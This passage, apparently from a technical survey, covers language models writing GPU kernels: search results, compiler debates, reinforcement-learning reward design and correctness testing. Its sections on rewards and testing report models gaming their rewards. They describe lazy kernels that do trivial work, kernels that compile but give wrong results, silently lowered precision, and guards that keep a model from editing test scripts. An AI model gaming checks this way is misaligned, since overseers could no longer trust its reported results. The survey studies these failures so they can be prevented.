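The strongest published search results are now for kernels that matter in current language models. With CAKE, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, an attention variant, without seeing the official code. The kernel processes a prompt 2.05× as fast as the official one, on average over six input shapes, and Ye and colleagues confirmed that it works in a complete serving system. When the model could read expert implementations, its versions were at least as fast as ten of the eleven and reached 96.5% of the speed of the other.

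In one of their results, the speedup depended heavily on what the timer covered. A single fused kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many small networks, was 6.2× faster when they timed the full function call but only 1.2× faster when they timed just the work on the GPU. Most of the gain came from replacing five GPU operations with two and from simpler memory handling around them. A user would get the full 6.2× if their program called the function the same way, but that figure is weak evidence of the quality of the arithmetic code.

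In November 2026, the cloud company Together AI launched a system that uses coding agents to rewrite the kernels of a serving system. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports gains of up to 3.7× in tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. This best-case figure measures the whole service rather than the speedup of a kernel.

### Do agents still need compilers?

If a model can write low-level code well, a compiler such as Triton's might no longer be necessary. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI as a Compiler* by giving GPT-6 Astra a Triton kernel and having it write the PTX that Triton's compiler would normally produce. The model could revise its code using test results and profiler output. The baseline was the same kernel compiled by Triton, with its settings tuned automatically for each GPU.

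On twelve common kernels and ten from recent research papers, the speedups ranged from 0.83× to 3.34×. For simple operations such as ReLU, the model only matched the compiler. FP16 matrix multiplication reached parity on two GPUs but only 0.83× on the H100, where the FP8 version reached 1.61×. The largest gain, 3.34×, was on BitDelta, a method that stores changes to a model's weights as single bits. The generated code unpacked the bits directly into the tensor cores' inputs, which Triton's compiler does not do.

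Memorised code probably doesn't explain these results. The model also correctly translated all the randomly generated kernels, which implement no known algorithm. When a kernel was named ReLU and its comments contained instructions to implement a different function, the model followed the code.

Speedups on the attention kernel FlashAttention varied from 1.08× to 1.37× across five runs, with a mean of 1.24×. The figure in the paper's abstract is the highest of these, 1.37×. The baseline was a Triton version of FlashAttention, so the speedups do not show that the model beat the hand-designed FlashAttention-4.

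This ability is recent. On FP16 matrix multiplication with the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73×, GPT-5.5 0.87× and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97×, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach 1.00×. Searching with a model is also much more expensive than compiling. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while the model's search cost up to $1.50 for most simple kernels and about $5 to $12 for a convolution or matrix multiplication. At $10 each, translating Meta's 8,000 Triton kernels for a new chip would cost $80,000. That is very little compared with the cost of the expert time such a move can require, but it would pay for only one set of input sizes per kernel.

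In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) expect the layers above the hardware to disappear. They work on ThunderKittens, a library that makes fast CUDA kernels easier to write. In 2025 they needed an abstraction layer like it to build a megakernel, which runs a large part of a model in one launch. In 2026 they used agents to build another without such a layer. They predict that CUDA notations, including their own, will disappear too, probably within a year. But they acknowledge that their agents still need to be told which instructions to use and how to divide the work among warps. They also note that teams sharing a library all test the same code, while each team's generated megakernel has its own bugs.

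TVM's developers took the opposite view in November 2026, in an argument quoted by Barber (2026) in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*. They argue that agents will still need a common representation of programs, with tools that check memory access and synchronisation, even though agents may one day write all the code and leave the compiler nothing to compile. Otherwise, every project would have to build these again. Sul and Ré also want to keep the tests and the knowledge of what makes a kernel correct, so the disagreement is over whether these need a shared program notation.

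Together AI's experience supports working without a structured representation, at least while writing the code. Barber reports that agents with full access to the source produced faster code than agents using one, because the representation could not express some of the optimisations. The company's engineers had expected the representation to help agents understand a large serving system, since the agents spent about 20% of their time reading source files. A store of expert knowledge also lowered the speedup by 25–31% for the same optimisation time, and expert-written strategies did worse than asking the agent to make the program as fast as possible.

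Barber, who works at Meta, thinks compilers are breaking up into separate tools and declines to predict a winner. One of his examples is OpenAI's change to Triton, whose compiler used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one combined instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. OpenAI removed this automatic step and had its coding agent write the instruction explicitly wherever its kernels needed it. Automatic rewriting helps people who don't want to think about such details, but in a search, a small edit can trigger or prevent a rewrite elsewhere and change the speed or the result for reasons the agent cannot see in the code.

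The case for TVM is strongest on checking. When Costa and colleagues required a proof that each generated kernel was equivalent to the original, the agent could use only instructions that the proof tool supported, which excluded many of the fast ones on new chips. On the B200, the speedup for FP16 matrix multiplication fell from 1.03× to 0.24×, and for FlashAttention from 1.37× to 0.78×. Costa and colleagues then extended the tool to cover more of these instructions, which increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines.

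## Training models to write kernels

The search methods in the previous section leave the language model unchanged, so whatever it works out on one task is lost by the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. Training changes the model's weights so that good kernels become more likely on the first attempt. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This suits kernels well because the harness can supply the score, called the reward, without human graders.

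### From a timed kernel to a change in the model

A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same task. The model writes a group of kernels, often 16. The harness turns each kernel's test and timing results into a reward. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to write kernels with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative advantage. If all 16 kernels sampled for a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Many developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates working kernels written by a stronger model.

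Kevin-32B, from July 2025, was the first model to learn CUDA through reinforcement learning over several turns. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, started from the open model QwQ-32B and used 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup over eager mode, and a failed one scored 0. Training on single attempts stalled after about 50 steps, partly because a kernel with one syntax error earned the same zero as a hopeless one. They then let the model revise its kernel over four turns and gave each turn some credit for what came later:

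reward for a turn = its score + 0.4 × the next score + 0.16 × the one after, and so on

Suppose the first kernel fails to compile, the second works at 0.8×, the third reaches 1.5× and the fourth fails. The scores are 0, 1.1, 1.8 and 0, and the rewards are 0.73, 1.82, 1.8 and 0. The first attempt gets a reward even though it failed to compile, because it led to a good kernel.

On 100 tasks held out of training, Kevin found a correct kernel for 82%, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Its mean speedup over eager mode was 1.10×, compared with 0.53× for QwQ-32B and 0.78× for OpenAI's o4-mini. These figures take the best of 128 kernels per task, from 16 runs of eight turns each. A single Kevin run averaged 0.40×, counting failures as zero. With 128 separate first attempts, Kevin reached only 0.65×. Much of its ability therefore came from revising its kernels. The test tasks were also similar to the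 training data, since 80 were new combinations of KernelBench's operators and the other 20 came from KernelBench itself.

Longer training eventually made the model produce nonsense. QwQ-32B always opens its reasoning with "Okay,". The first warning came about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared, when odd variants such as "Okay Amigos" became more common.

### Why raw speedup makes a poor reward

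When the reward is based on raw speedup, a few tasks can dominate the total because speedup has no upper limit. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, for example, the reference multiplies a matrix that is almost all zeros. CUDA Agent, a system described below, wrote a kernel for this task that ran 73.31× as fast as torch.compile, which adds 72.31 to the reward compared with a 1× kernel. Speeding up an ordinary convolution from 1× to 1.3× may take far more skill but adds only 0.3, so the one easy task counts for as much as 241 such gains.

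GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this imbalance between tasks, but an outlier can still distort the advantages within a group. Suppose eight of 16 kernels fail and score 0, seven score 1.2, and a timing error gives the last one 50. The group mean is 3.65, so the seven good kernels have an advantage of −0.20, barely better than the failures' −0.30, and training makes the model less likely to write them. If the harness capped the speedup at 3, their advantage would be +0.59. A faulty test causes the same distortion, and the model can also learn to exploit it again.

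How to score failed kernels is less settled. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models for AMD's GPUs, limits the speedup term in the reward and gives partial credit to kernels that compile, because correct ones are rare early in training. When Baronio and colleagues tried partial credit, their model started to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. Whether partial credit helps probably depends on how often the starting model writes correct kernels.

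### CUDA Agent

In *CUDA Agent* (2026), Dai, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University replaced the speedup ratio with four fixed rewards. They trained ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness check | −1 |
| Correct, but not clearly faster than eager mode | 1 |
| Clearly faster than eager mode only | 2 |
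| Clearly faster than both eager mode and torch.compile | 3 |

"Clearly faster" means the kernel cuts the baseline's running time by more than 5%, a speedup of more than about 1.053×. The margin keeps small timing fluctuations from earning a reward. A kernel with a 1.06× speedup over both baselines earns the same reward of 3 as one with a 73× speedup.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a harness but no expert kernels to imitate, so Dai and colleagues could generate their training data. They collected operators from PyTorch and Transformers, a library of ready-made models, and had a language model chain up to five PyTorch operators into new tasks. They dropped tasks with random outputs, tasks whose outputs hardly depended on the input, and tasks that took less than 1 or more than 100 milliseconds in eager mode. They also removed tasks that closely matched those in KernelBench. Of the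 6,000 tasks left, 84% combine two operators.

During training, the model has up to 150 turns to profile the reference implementation, write and compile CUDA files, run the test and timing scripts, and revise its code. It is instructed to make the code at least 5% faster than torch.compile, and as fast as possible. The model may call cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and must use cuDNN for convolutions, so for many tasks its main job is to decide which operations to fuse around a library call.

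Several measures keep the model from exploiting the reward. File permissions stop it from changing the test and timing scripts, and the harness blocks calls to PyTorch's versions of the operations. The timing script warms up first, waits for the GPU to finish and averages repeated runs. The model has no web access. The correctness check is still KernelBench's.

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues blame the scarcity of CUDA code in the model's original training data. The model gives some CUDA tokens probabilities near one in a billion. At probabilities that low, small rounding differences between the text-generation and training software can produce huge errors in the updates. They therefore added a warm-up, in which they trained the model on single attempts, fine-tuned it on its own successful multi-turn runs, and separately prepared the critic, a second network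 that predicts the reward. The main training then ran for 150 steps.

The table shows results on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The last row shows a version trained with raw speedup over torch.compile as its reward, or −1 for failures.

| Model | Correct | Faster than eager | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over eager | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95× | 0.69× |
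| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 1.92× | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.99× | 1.46× |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |
| CUDA Agent, raw speedup reward | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70× | 1.25× |

The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels only, using the best kernel from the whole run for each task. The general models had the same environment and tools, so this comparison is fairer than most.

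Changing the reward hardly affected correctness, but the share of tasks on which the kernels ran faster than torch.compile changed by 36 percentage points. Dai and colleagues give one result per reward, and training runs vary, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The fixed rewards also produced higher average speedups, even though they give no extra credit beyond a 5% speedup. Perhaps the instruction to keep optimising was enough, or perhaps the techniques needed to reach 5% on hard tasks bring large gains on easier ones. Feedback mattered more than the reward, since a version trained to write its kernel in one attempt was faster than torch.compile on only 14.1% of tasks.

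People quote different figures for these results. The abstract gives the share of tasks faster than torch.compile as 100%, 100% and 92% on the three levels, while the results table gives 97%, 100% and 90%, which match the overall 96.8%. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* gives 99% for Level 1, but that figure is for the comparison with eager mode. All of these percentages are shares of tasks, so "100% faster" means faster on every task, not twice as fast.

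Some of the largest speedups come from using algebra to avoid unnecessary work. One Level 2 task multiplies 1,024 inputs by an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix and then adds up each row of the result. Adding up the weights first gives the same answer with about 84 million operations instead of 137 billion. A kernel that did this ran 24.04× as fast as torch.compile, but real code seldom contains this much waste.

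On a ResNet block, which is closer to real work, the speedup over torch.compile was 3.59×. The model folded the normalisation steps into the convolution weights and used a cuDNN call that fuses several operations. Its code turns TF32 off for the whole program when it finishes. PyTorch normally allows TF32 in convolutions, so anyone repeating the measurement should restore that setting before timing the baseline.

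### Dr. Kernel and lazy optimisation

A model can also earn rewards by replacing a trivial part of the computation and leaving the rest to PyTorch. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lazy optimisation. In one of its examples, the generated kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86.15% for a version that fused the operations properly.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton. The models first imitated 8,000 five-turn sessions by GPT-5 and then went through reinforcement learning with three turns per task. The reward for a correct kernel was 1 plus its speedup over PyTorch, capped at 3. To discourage kernels that did only a small part of the work, they added the generated code's share of GPU time to the reward. They also discarded training samples with a share below 30%, kept all those above 40%, and kept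 a rising fraction in between. These two changes raised the proportion of kernels that were at least 1.2× as fast as PyTorch's eager mode, which an earlier fix for unstable training had not done.

Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term is large enough to stop the model from gaining reward with slow code that takes over the whole computation. The arithmetic doesn't fully support this. A lazy kernel at 1× gets a reward of about 2, while a kernel that does all the work at half the speed gets 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Rewarding the slow kernel more may still be useful early in training, since it gives the model something to improve.

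They also found that GRPO shrinks the average update because it compares each kernel's reward with a group mean that includes that same reward. For a group of N, the update is multiplied by 1 − 1/N, so it shrinks by 6% with 16 kernels and by half if only two runs reach the last turn. Comparing each kernel's reward with the mean of the others fixes this. In their experiments, training with this correction kept improving after ordinary GRPO had levelled off at around 200 steps. Without a check that the Triton kernel had run, training stalled after about 50 steps.

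The results depend heavily on the baseline. The table shows the share of generated Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least 1.2× as fast as each baseline.

| Model | Against eager mode | Against torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the 8B model's rate against eager mode, which was 5.6% after imitation alone. With more turns, the 14B model reached 31.6%, or 47.8% when the best kernel from any turn counted. The abstract compares both figures with GPT-5's 28.6%, but GPT-5 had at most three turns. On whole networks, the 14B model reached 1.2%, compared with GPT-5's 12%.

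### KernelZero

Kevin, CUDA Agent and Dr. Kernel all learned from task sets fixed in advance. As a model improves, more of those tasks become too easy to teach it anything. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, published in September, train a second model to keep supplying suitable ones. The Proposer receives two or three PyTorch functions and writes a task that uses them. The Coder then makes five attempts at a kernel. If c is the share of correct attempts, the Proposer's reward is

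1 − 2 × |c − 0.5|

The reward is highest for tasks that the Coder solves about half the time, and it is −1 for tasks that do not run. The two models, each with 7 billion parameters, take turns training.

The Coder receives a reward of 0 for a wrong kernel and 1 for a correct one. If at least half the kernels in the group are correct, each correct kernel also gets a speed bonus, depending on where its speed falls between the slowest and fastest correct ones. The bonus is at most 0.1, which limits how much a timing error can add to the reward. For example, if three of five kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.8×, 1.0× and 1.6×, their rewards are 1, 1.025 and 1.1.

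Most of the improvement in correctness came before reinforcement learning. The original model wrote correct CUDA kernels on 6.5% of first attempts at Level 1 tasks. Training it to imitate tested kernels from the larger open model gpt-oss-120B raised this to 70.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.8%. The Level 2 figures were 0.4%, 59% and 69.6%. Freezing the Proposer halfway through lowered the final CUDA result by 0.9 points on Level 1 and 5.2 on Level 2, so fresh tasks helped, mainly on the fused operations.

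The abstract's claim that KernelZero surpasses Claude 4.5 Sonnet on CUDA is about correctness, and Claude was slightly ahead on Level 1 first attempts, with 76.4% correct. Only 17.6% of KernelZero's first attempts in CUDA on Level 1 and 2.4% on Level 2 were both correct and faster than eager mode, compared with 43.9% and 65.4% in Triton. Ke and colleagues point out that their CUDA kernels could not call cuBLAS or cuDNN, while the PyTorch baseline did. CUDA Agent could call both, so comparing the two systems' CUDA speedups would be misleading.

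The evidence for delaying the speed reward is thin. A Coder that never received it was correct 74.85% of the time and produced kernels at least 1.5× as fast as eager mode 9.75% of the time. With the speed reward active once 90% of a group was correct, the figures were 73.15% and 11.00%. The gain in fast kernels amounts to two or three of the 200 tasks.

### A trained specialist or a general model with search

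KernelZero's reinforcement learning took about 293 GPU-hours on A100s, based on the reported hardware and times. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost under $600, excluding the imitation stage. *KernelFoundry* (2026), which searches with general-purpose models without further training, puts the cost of 160 candidates for one kernel at $5.74 with o3-mini and $17.34 with GPT-5.4. KernelZero's reinforcement learning therefore cost about as much as 100 searches with o3-mini or 34 with GPT-5.4, although the resulting kernels are not of equal quality.

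Search can be even cheaper: in *AdaExplore* (2026), 100 steps on each of 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini cost $323, including about $200 for one-time preparation. At the other extreme, CUDA Agent used 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs just for testing and timing, in addition to those needed to train a very large model. Such an investment could pay off for a company that needs thousands of kernels, but is unlikely to if it needs only twenty.

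General models have also gone further than specialist models on difficult kernels. The four specialists above were tested on KernelBench or similar tasks, with fixed shapes, while Oliaro and colleagues used general coding agents to write attention kernels that had to work across many configurations. Their Hopper kernel was correct in all 182 test cases and 1.16× as fast as FlashAttention's Hopper version. Their Blackwell kernel was correct in all 154 and 1.46× as fast as FlashAttention-4. Against the fastest available implementation, the speedups were 1.10× and 1.07×. The agents took days and needed 40 messages from humans.

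A model trained specifically to write kernels may not keep its lead over general models. In Ke and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correct CUDA kernels on 26.7% of first attempts at Level 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 76.4%, without any kernel training by its users. To keep up, a team that trains its own model has to repeat the training on a newer base model.

The case for specialised models is stronger where general models have seen little relevant code. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model for Huawei's Ascend chips. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write optimisation scripts for the TVM compiler. This model did better than six frontier models and produced faster kernels than TVM's own search in much less time, though only for computations with fixed shapes.

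Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* applies reinforcement learning to a frontier model that can run the harness and search a database and the web as it works. In TTT-Discover, a trained model proposes the edits inside a search. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) reuses that search procedure without training the models. Developers can also train models on the records of a search, as Meta does with those from its production system.

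## Testing whether a kernel computes the right result

A weak correctness test accepts some wrong kernels, so a search keeps them and training rewards a model for writing them. A good test is hard to write, partly because two correct kernels rarely produce identical outputs.

### Why correct kernels disagree

As the first section's example showed, rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. Just changing the number of threads that share the sum can change that order.

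The size of the disagreement depends on the number format. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from rounding a single number: 2⁻²⁴ in FP32, 2⁻¹¹ in FP16 and 2⁻⁸ in BF16. When a kernel adds up n products xᵢyᵢ, the classical limit on the error, which Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, takes as a starting point, is approximately

n × u × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

Rounding errors partly cancel, so in practice the error grows more like √n than n.

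Each output of the example layer in the first section is a sum of 1,024 products. If the kernel keeps the running total in FP32, n × u is 0.00006 and √n × u is 0.000002. Rounding the output to BF16 then adds a relative error of up to 0.004, so the final rounding usually matters much more than the order of addition.

The limit grows with the sizes of the products, but the result can be small if positive and negative products cancel. Even a correct kernel can then have a large relative error.

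### Choosing a tolerance

Most tests accept an output y if every entry is close enough to the reference output r:

|y − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for small entries, and the relative tolerance, rtol, for large ones. With both set to 0.01, any output from 98.99 to 101.01 passes when the reference value is 100. When the reference value is 0.001, any output from about −0.009 to 0.011 passes, including zero.

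The rule is therefore too loose for operations whose correct outputs are tiny. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that a tensor of zeros passes KernelBench's check on 4 of the first 60 Level 1 tasks in BF16. One of these tasks is a softmax, which turns each row of 393,216 entries into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the average correct entry is about 0.0000025. One generated kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so its rows summed to 384. It passed the check, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days.

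They now measure the error relative to the size of the whole output:

‖y − r‖ ÷ ‖r‖ < 0.02

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. An output of all zeros has an error of exactly 1, so it fails whatever the scale of the values. Because a single wrong entry may barely change this total, they also limit the largest error relative to the largest entry. If an operation's output has a known property, such as rows that sum to 1, they check that too.

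A tolerance can also be too strict. Shi tested correct kernels from Liger, a library for training language models, and PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs. Often the reference was less accurate than the kernel. For one gradient value, the accurate answer was 0.00146491. Liger's kernel gave 0.00146484, and PyTorch's BF16 reference gave 0.0018158. Computing the reference in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) avoids this problem.

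Even with a perfect reference, no single tolerance suits every input. Shi measured the smallest tolerance that accepts all correct BF16 versions of one normalisation gradient. Against the PyTorch reference, it was 0.00625 for normally distributed inputs and twenty times larger, 0.125, for rows with values very close to zero.

Shi's tool, numoracle, instead calculates a separate limit for each output entry from the inputs and the points at which the kernel rounds. It caught 50 of 53 faults injected into Liger's kernels and rejected no correct run. Of 400 tuned fixed-tolerance configurations, none that kept false alarms to 1% in every group of inputs caught more than 31 faults. The injected faults were artificial, but the tool also detected six of seven past bugs from Liger and a similar library, Unsloth. It requires 10 to 29 lines of code describing each kernel's rounding, which is reasonable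 for a kernel that many people will use.

Shi estimates that across 11 open-source kernel libraries, developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a system for serving language models, had both tolerances set to 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset.

*The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production. Rounding a correct result to FP16 can be enough to fail this stricter test, because neighbouring FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. The paper nevertheless describes the new tolerance as matching FP16's precision.

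### A numerical failure, worked through

LayerNorm, a normalisation step in many language models, subtracts the mean of each row and divides by the row's standard deviation. A kernel can get the variance in one pass over the data by adding up the values and their squares, and then using

variance = E[x²] − E[x]²

where E is the average over the row. The formula is exact on paper. Take a row with a mean of 10,000 and a variance of 1:

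- E[x²] = 10,000² + 1 = 100,000,001
- E[x]² = 100,000,000

FP32 keeps 24 significant bits, so FP32 numbers between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, a range that includes 10⁸, are 8 apart. The kernel therefore stores 100,000,001 as 100,000,000, and the subtraction gives 0. Rounding during the long sums can move either average by steps of 8, so the result may also be 8 or −8, but it can never be 1.

LayerNorm then divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant, typically 0.00001. A computed variance of 0 makes the outputs 316 times too large. One of 8 makes them about a third of the right size, and one of −8 produces NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result.

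A kernel that computes variance as the mean of x² minus the squared mean can pass a test with ordinary random inputs, because their mean is near 0 and the subtraction loses almost no precision. Adding 10,000 to every input exposes the error. The usual fix is to compute the mean first and then average (x − mean)². FP32 numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, which is precise enough for this method.

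This is a natural mistake for a model, because one pass over the data is faster than two. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) includes a generated LayerNorm kernel that sums the values and their squares in one pass.

### Shapes and memory layouts

Kernels process data in blocks of fixed size, and the last block is often partly full. The kernel has to fill the empty places with a value that does not affect the result. For softmax that value is −∞, because exp(−∞) = 0. If the kernel uses 0 instead, each empty place adds exp(0) = 1 to the total. Three scores of 0 in a block of four then get 1/4 each instead of 1/3.

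In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted this bug in a Triton softmax. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases and on 6 of 10 chosen to have awkward sizes. It passed all 10 cases with regular sizes such as 256, which fill their blocks exactly. Sarkar wrote the bugs by hand, so the experiment shows which mistakes a one-shape test misses, but not how often models make them.

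Models do make this mistake. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated kernel that averages exponentials and pads its input with 0, so every empty place counts as 1, the exponential of 0. Of 352 revisions by the system that wrote this kernel, 101 corrected masks, the conditions that mark which places hold real data.

A test should include sizes of 1 and 3, as well as sizes just above and below the block size. A kernel written for a single shape doesn't have to work on others, but it should return an error for them instead of wrong numbers.

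Memory layout causes similar errors. PyTorch can transpose a matrix by changing only its strides (the distances in memory between neighbouring entries along each dimension), without moving any data. A kernel that assumes neighbouring entries are adjacent in memory will then read the wrong numbers. Unsloth had a bug of this kind in a normalisation gradient, and Shi reproduced it. Testing with transposed and sliced inputs exposes such bugs. A kernel can first copy these inputs into the standard layout, but the copy takes time and memory, and speed measurements should include that time.

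### Out-of-bounds access

A kernel that reads past the end of its data may crash, or it may read leftover values and keep running. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD's MI300X that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax. It requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory, 256 more than the chip allows. AMD's software at the time launched it anyway, and part of the kernel worked on uninitialised memory. The output still passed with tolerances of 0.001 because correct softmax values over 16,384 entries average 0.00006, far below the tolerance.

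Wafer's engineers became suspicious because the reported speedup was 104.89× and the implied arithmetic rate was far beyond the chip's limit. They added a test that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The kernel failed the test because leftover values change between runs. The next version of AMD's software won't launch the kernel.

Checking tools find such errors more directly. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer monitors a kernel's memory accesses as it runs and reports invalid ones. It can also detect some of the concurrency errors described below.

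### Races and streams

A race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order of their accesses. In a tiled matrix multiplication, the threads of a block first copy a tile into shared memory and then all read from it. Without a barrier between the two steps, a fast thread can read an entry before a slow thread has written it. The kernel may still give the right answer on nearly every run.

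The generated kernel for averaging exponentials in KernelBenchX has a race condition as well as the padding error. Its first block sets the output to zero, and every block then adds its share. Blocks can run in any order, so if the first block starts late, it erases what other blocks have already added. The launching code should zero the output before the kernel starts.

Running a kernel repeatedly can reveal a race condition, but some correct kernels also give slightly different results each time. They let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the order affects how the last digits are rounded. A sensible test compares the variation with the expected rounding error and flags anything larger for investigation.

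A similar problem occurs between tasks in different GPU streams. A stream is a queue whose tasks run in order, but tasks in different streams can overlap. If PyTorch prepares the input on one stream and the kernel runs on another, the kernel may start before the input is ready. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) reproduced such a fault in LMCache, software that stores a language model's intermediate results for reuse. The test scheduled a read of a buffer containing 0, then had LMCache overwrite it with 53. The read should have returned 0, but it returned 53 because the overwrite did not wait for it. Versions that kept the two operations in order passed all 720 checks.

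Tests that use only the default stream will miss this. A better test runs the kernel on another stream and deliberately delays the step that prepares its input.

### Stale data, lower precision and wrong gradients

Some kernels save time by preparing their weights once, for example by converting them to another format or, as in CUDA Agent's ResNet block, by folding normalisation into them. If the weights later change and the kernel keeps using its prepared copy, the results are wrong. A single call cannot detect this error, so a test needs to call the kernel, change the weights in place and call it again.

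Other stored data can go stale too. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) includes a user's report that a Llama 2 model scored worse when evaluated during training than in a separate run afterwards. The user said the software was reusing index data from an earlier batch, which could make a matrix multiplication pick the wrong data.

Lower precision is harder to notice because the results look plausible. In *CuTeGen*, Saba, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand the kernels that their system and an earlier one, CudaForge, had written with GPT-5 for 209 KernelBench tasks. CudaForge had lowered precision to gain speed in 24% of cases, and many of those kernels still passed the tolerance check. The 24% is a share of the kernels with a reported speedup according to the paper's text, but a share of all tasks according to its table. The figure for CuTeGen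 was 0%, which Saba and colleagues partly attribute to prompts that told the model to preserve precision.

A well-chosen input can reveal that a kernel uses lower precision, without anyone inspecting the code. For a matrix multiplication, let one row of the first matrix be (4097, 4096) and one column of the second be (1, −1), with zeros elsewhere. In FP32 the result is 1. FP16, BF16 and TF32 all round 4097 to 4096, so a kernel that converts its inputs to any of these formats returns 0, a difference too large for any sensible tolerance. Whether lower precision counts as an error depends on what the user asked for, but the developer should disclose it.

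A kernel for training also needs correct gradients, but KernelBench tests only the forward pass. A custom kernel without a backward pass can cut off the gradients to every layer before it. If later layers still receive gradients, training continues without an error message while the earlier layers stop learning. A backward-pass test compares the gradient for every input and weight with an FP64 reference gradient from PyTorch, and it also covers unusual shapes and layouts.

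### How weak tests misled

Some of KernelBench's original tasks could not distinguish correct kernels from incorrect ones. For example, one pattern takes the mean of a softmax. The entries of a softmax always sum to 1, so their mean is 1 divided by the number of entries, whatever the input. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes filters that removed tasks whose outputs all lay within ±0.01, hardly varied between random inputs, or were nearly uniform along a dimension. METR reports that 45 of the 250 tasks were removed, while KernelBench's developers report 43.

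The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the developers then repaired the benchmark. They changed Level 1 tasks whose outputs collapsed towards zero and reordered Level 2 operations that cancelled one another. In Level 3, they made recurrent networks take their hidden state as an input, so that nothing carries over between calls. They replaced a task only when they could not repair it. They also added a function that draws test inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but kept the normal distribution as the default.

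The repairs were incomplete. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden tests on scaled and negated inputs, but still had to exclude three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero. Version 0.1 also enlarged many tasks to make them easier to time. A longer softmax row has smaller entries, so incorrect values are more likely to fall within the tolerance.

Even on a sound task, a wrong kernel can pass if the test inputs are too similar. Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each KernelBench Level 1 task and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to detect them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels that Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI had generated. They found that KernelBench's own check had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

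This is strong evidence that the original check was too weak, but the accompanying example is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues write that their LayerNorm kernel reads uninitialised memory when it has more threads than values. In the printed code, all threads write their entries before any thread reads them, so the error would occur only if the launching code reserved too little memory.

*Measuring the Checker* (2026) made small deliberate changes to kernels and counted how many KernelBench's check missed. The check, which uses random inputs and a loose tolerance, missed 16.9% of the changes overall. It missed 8.7% of ordinary arithmetic faults, 27.8% of synchronisation faults and 78.6% of precision faults.

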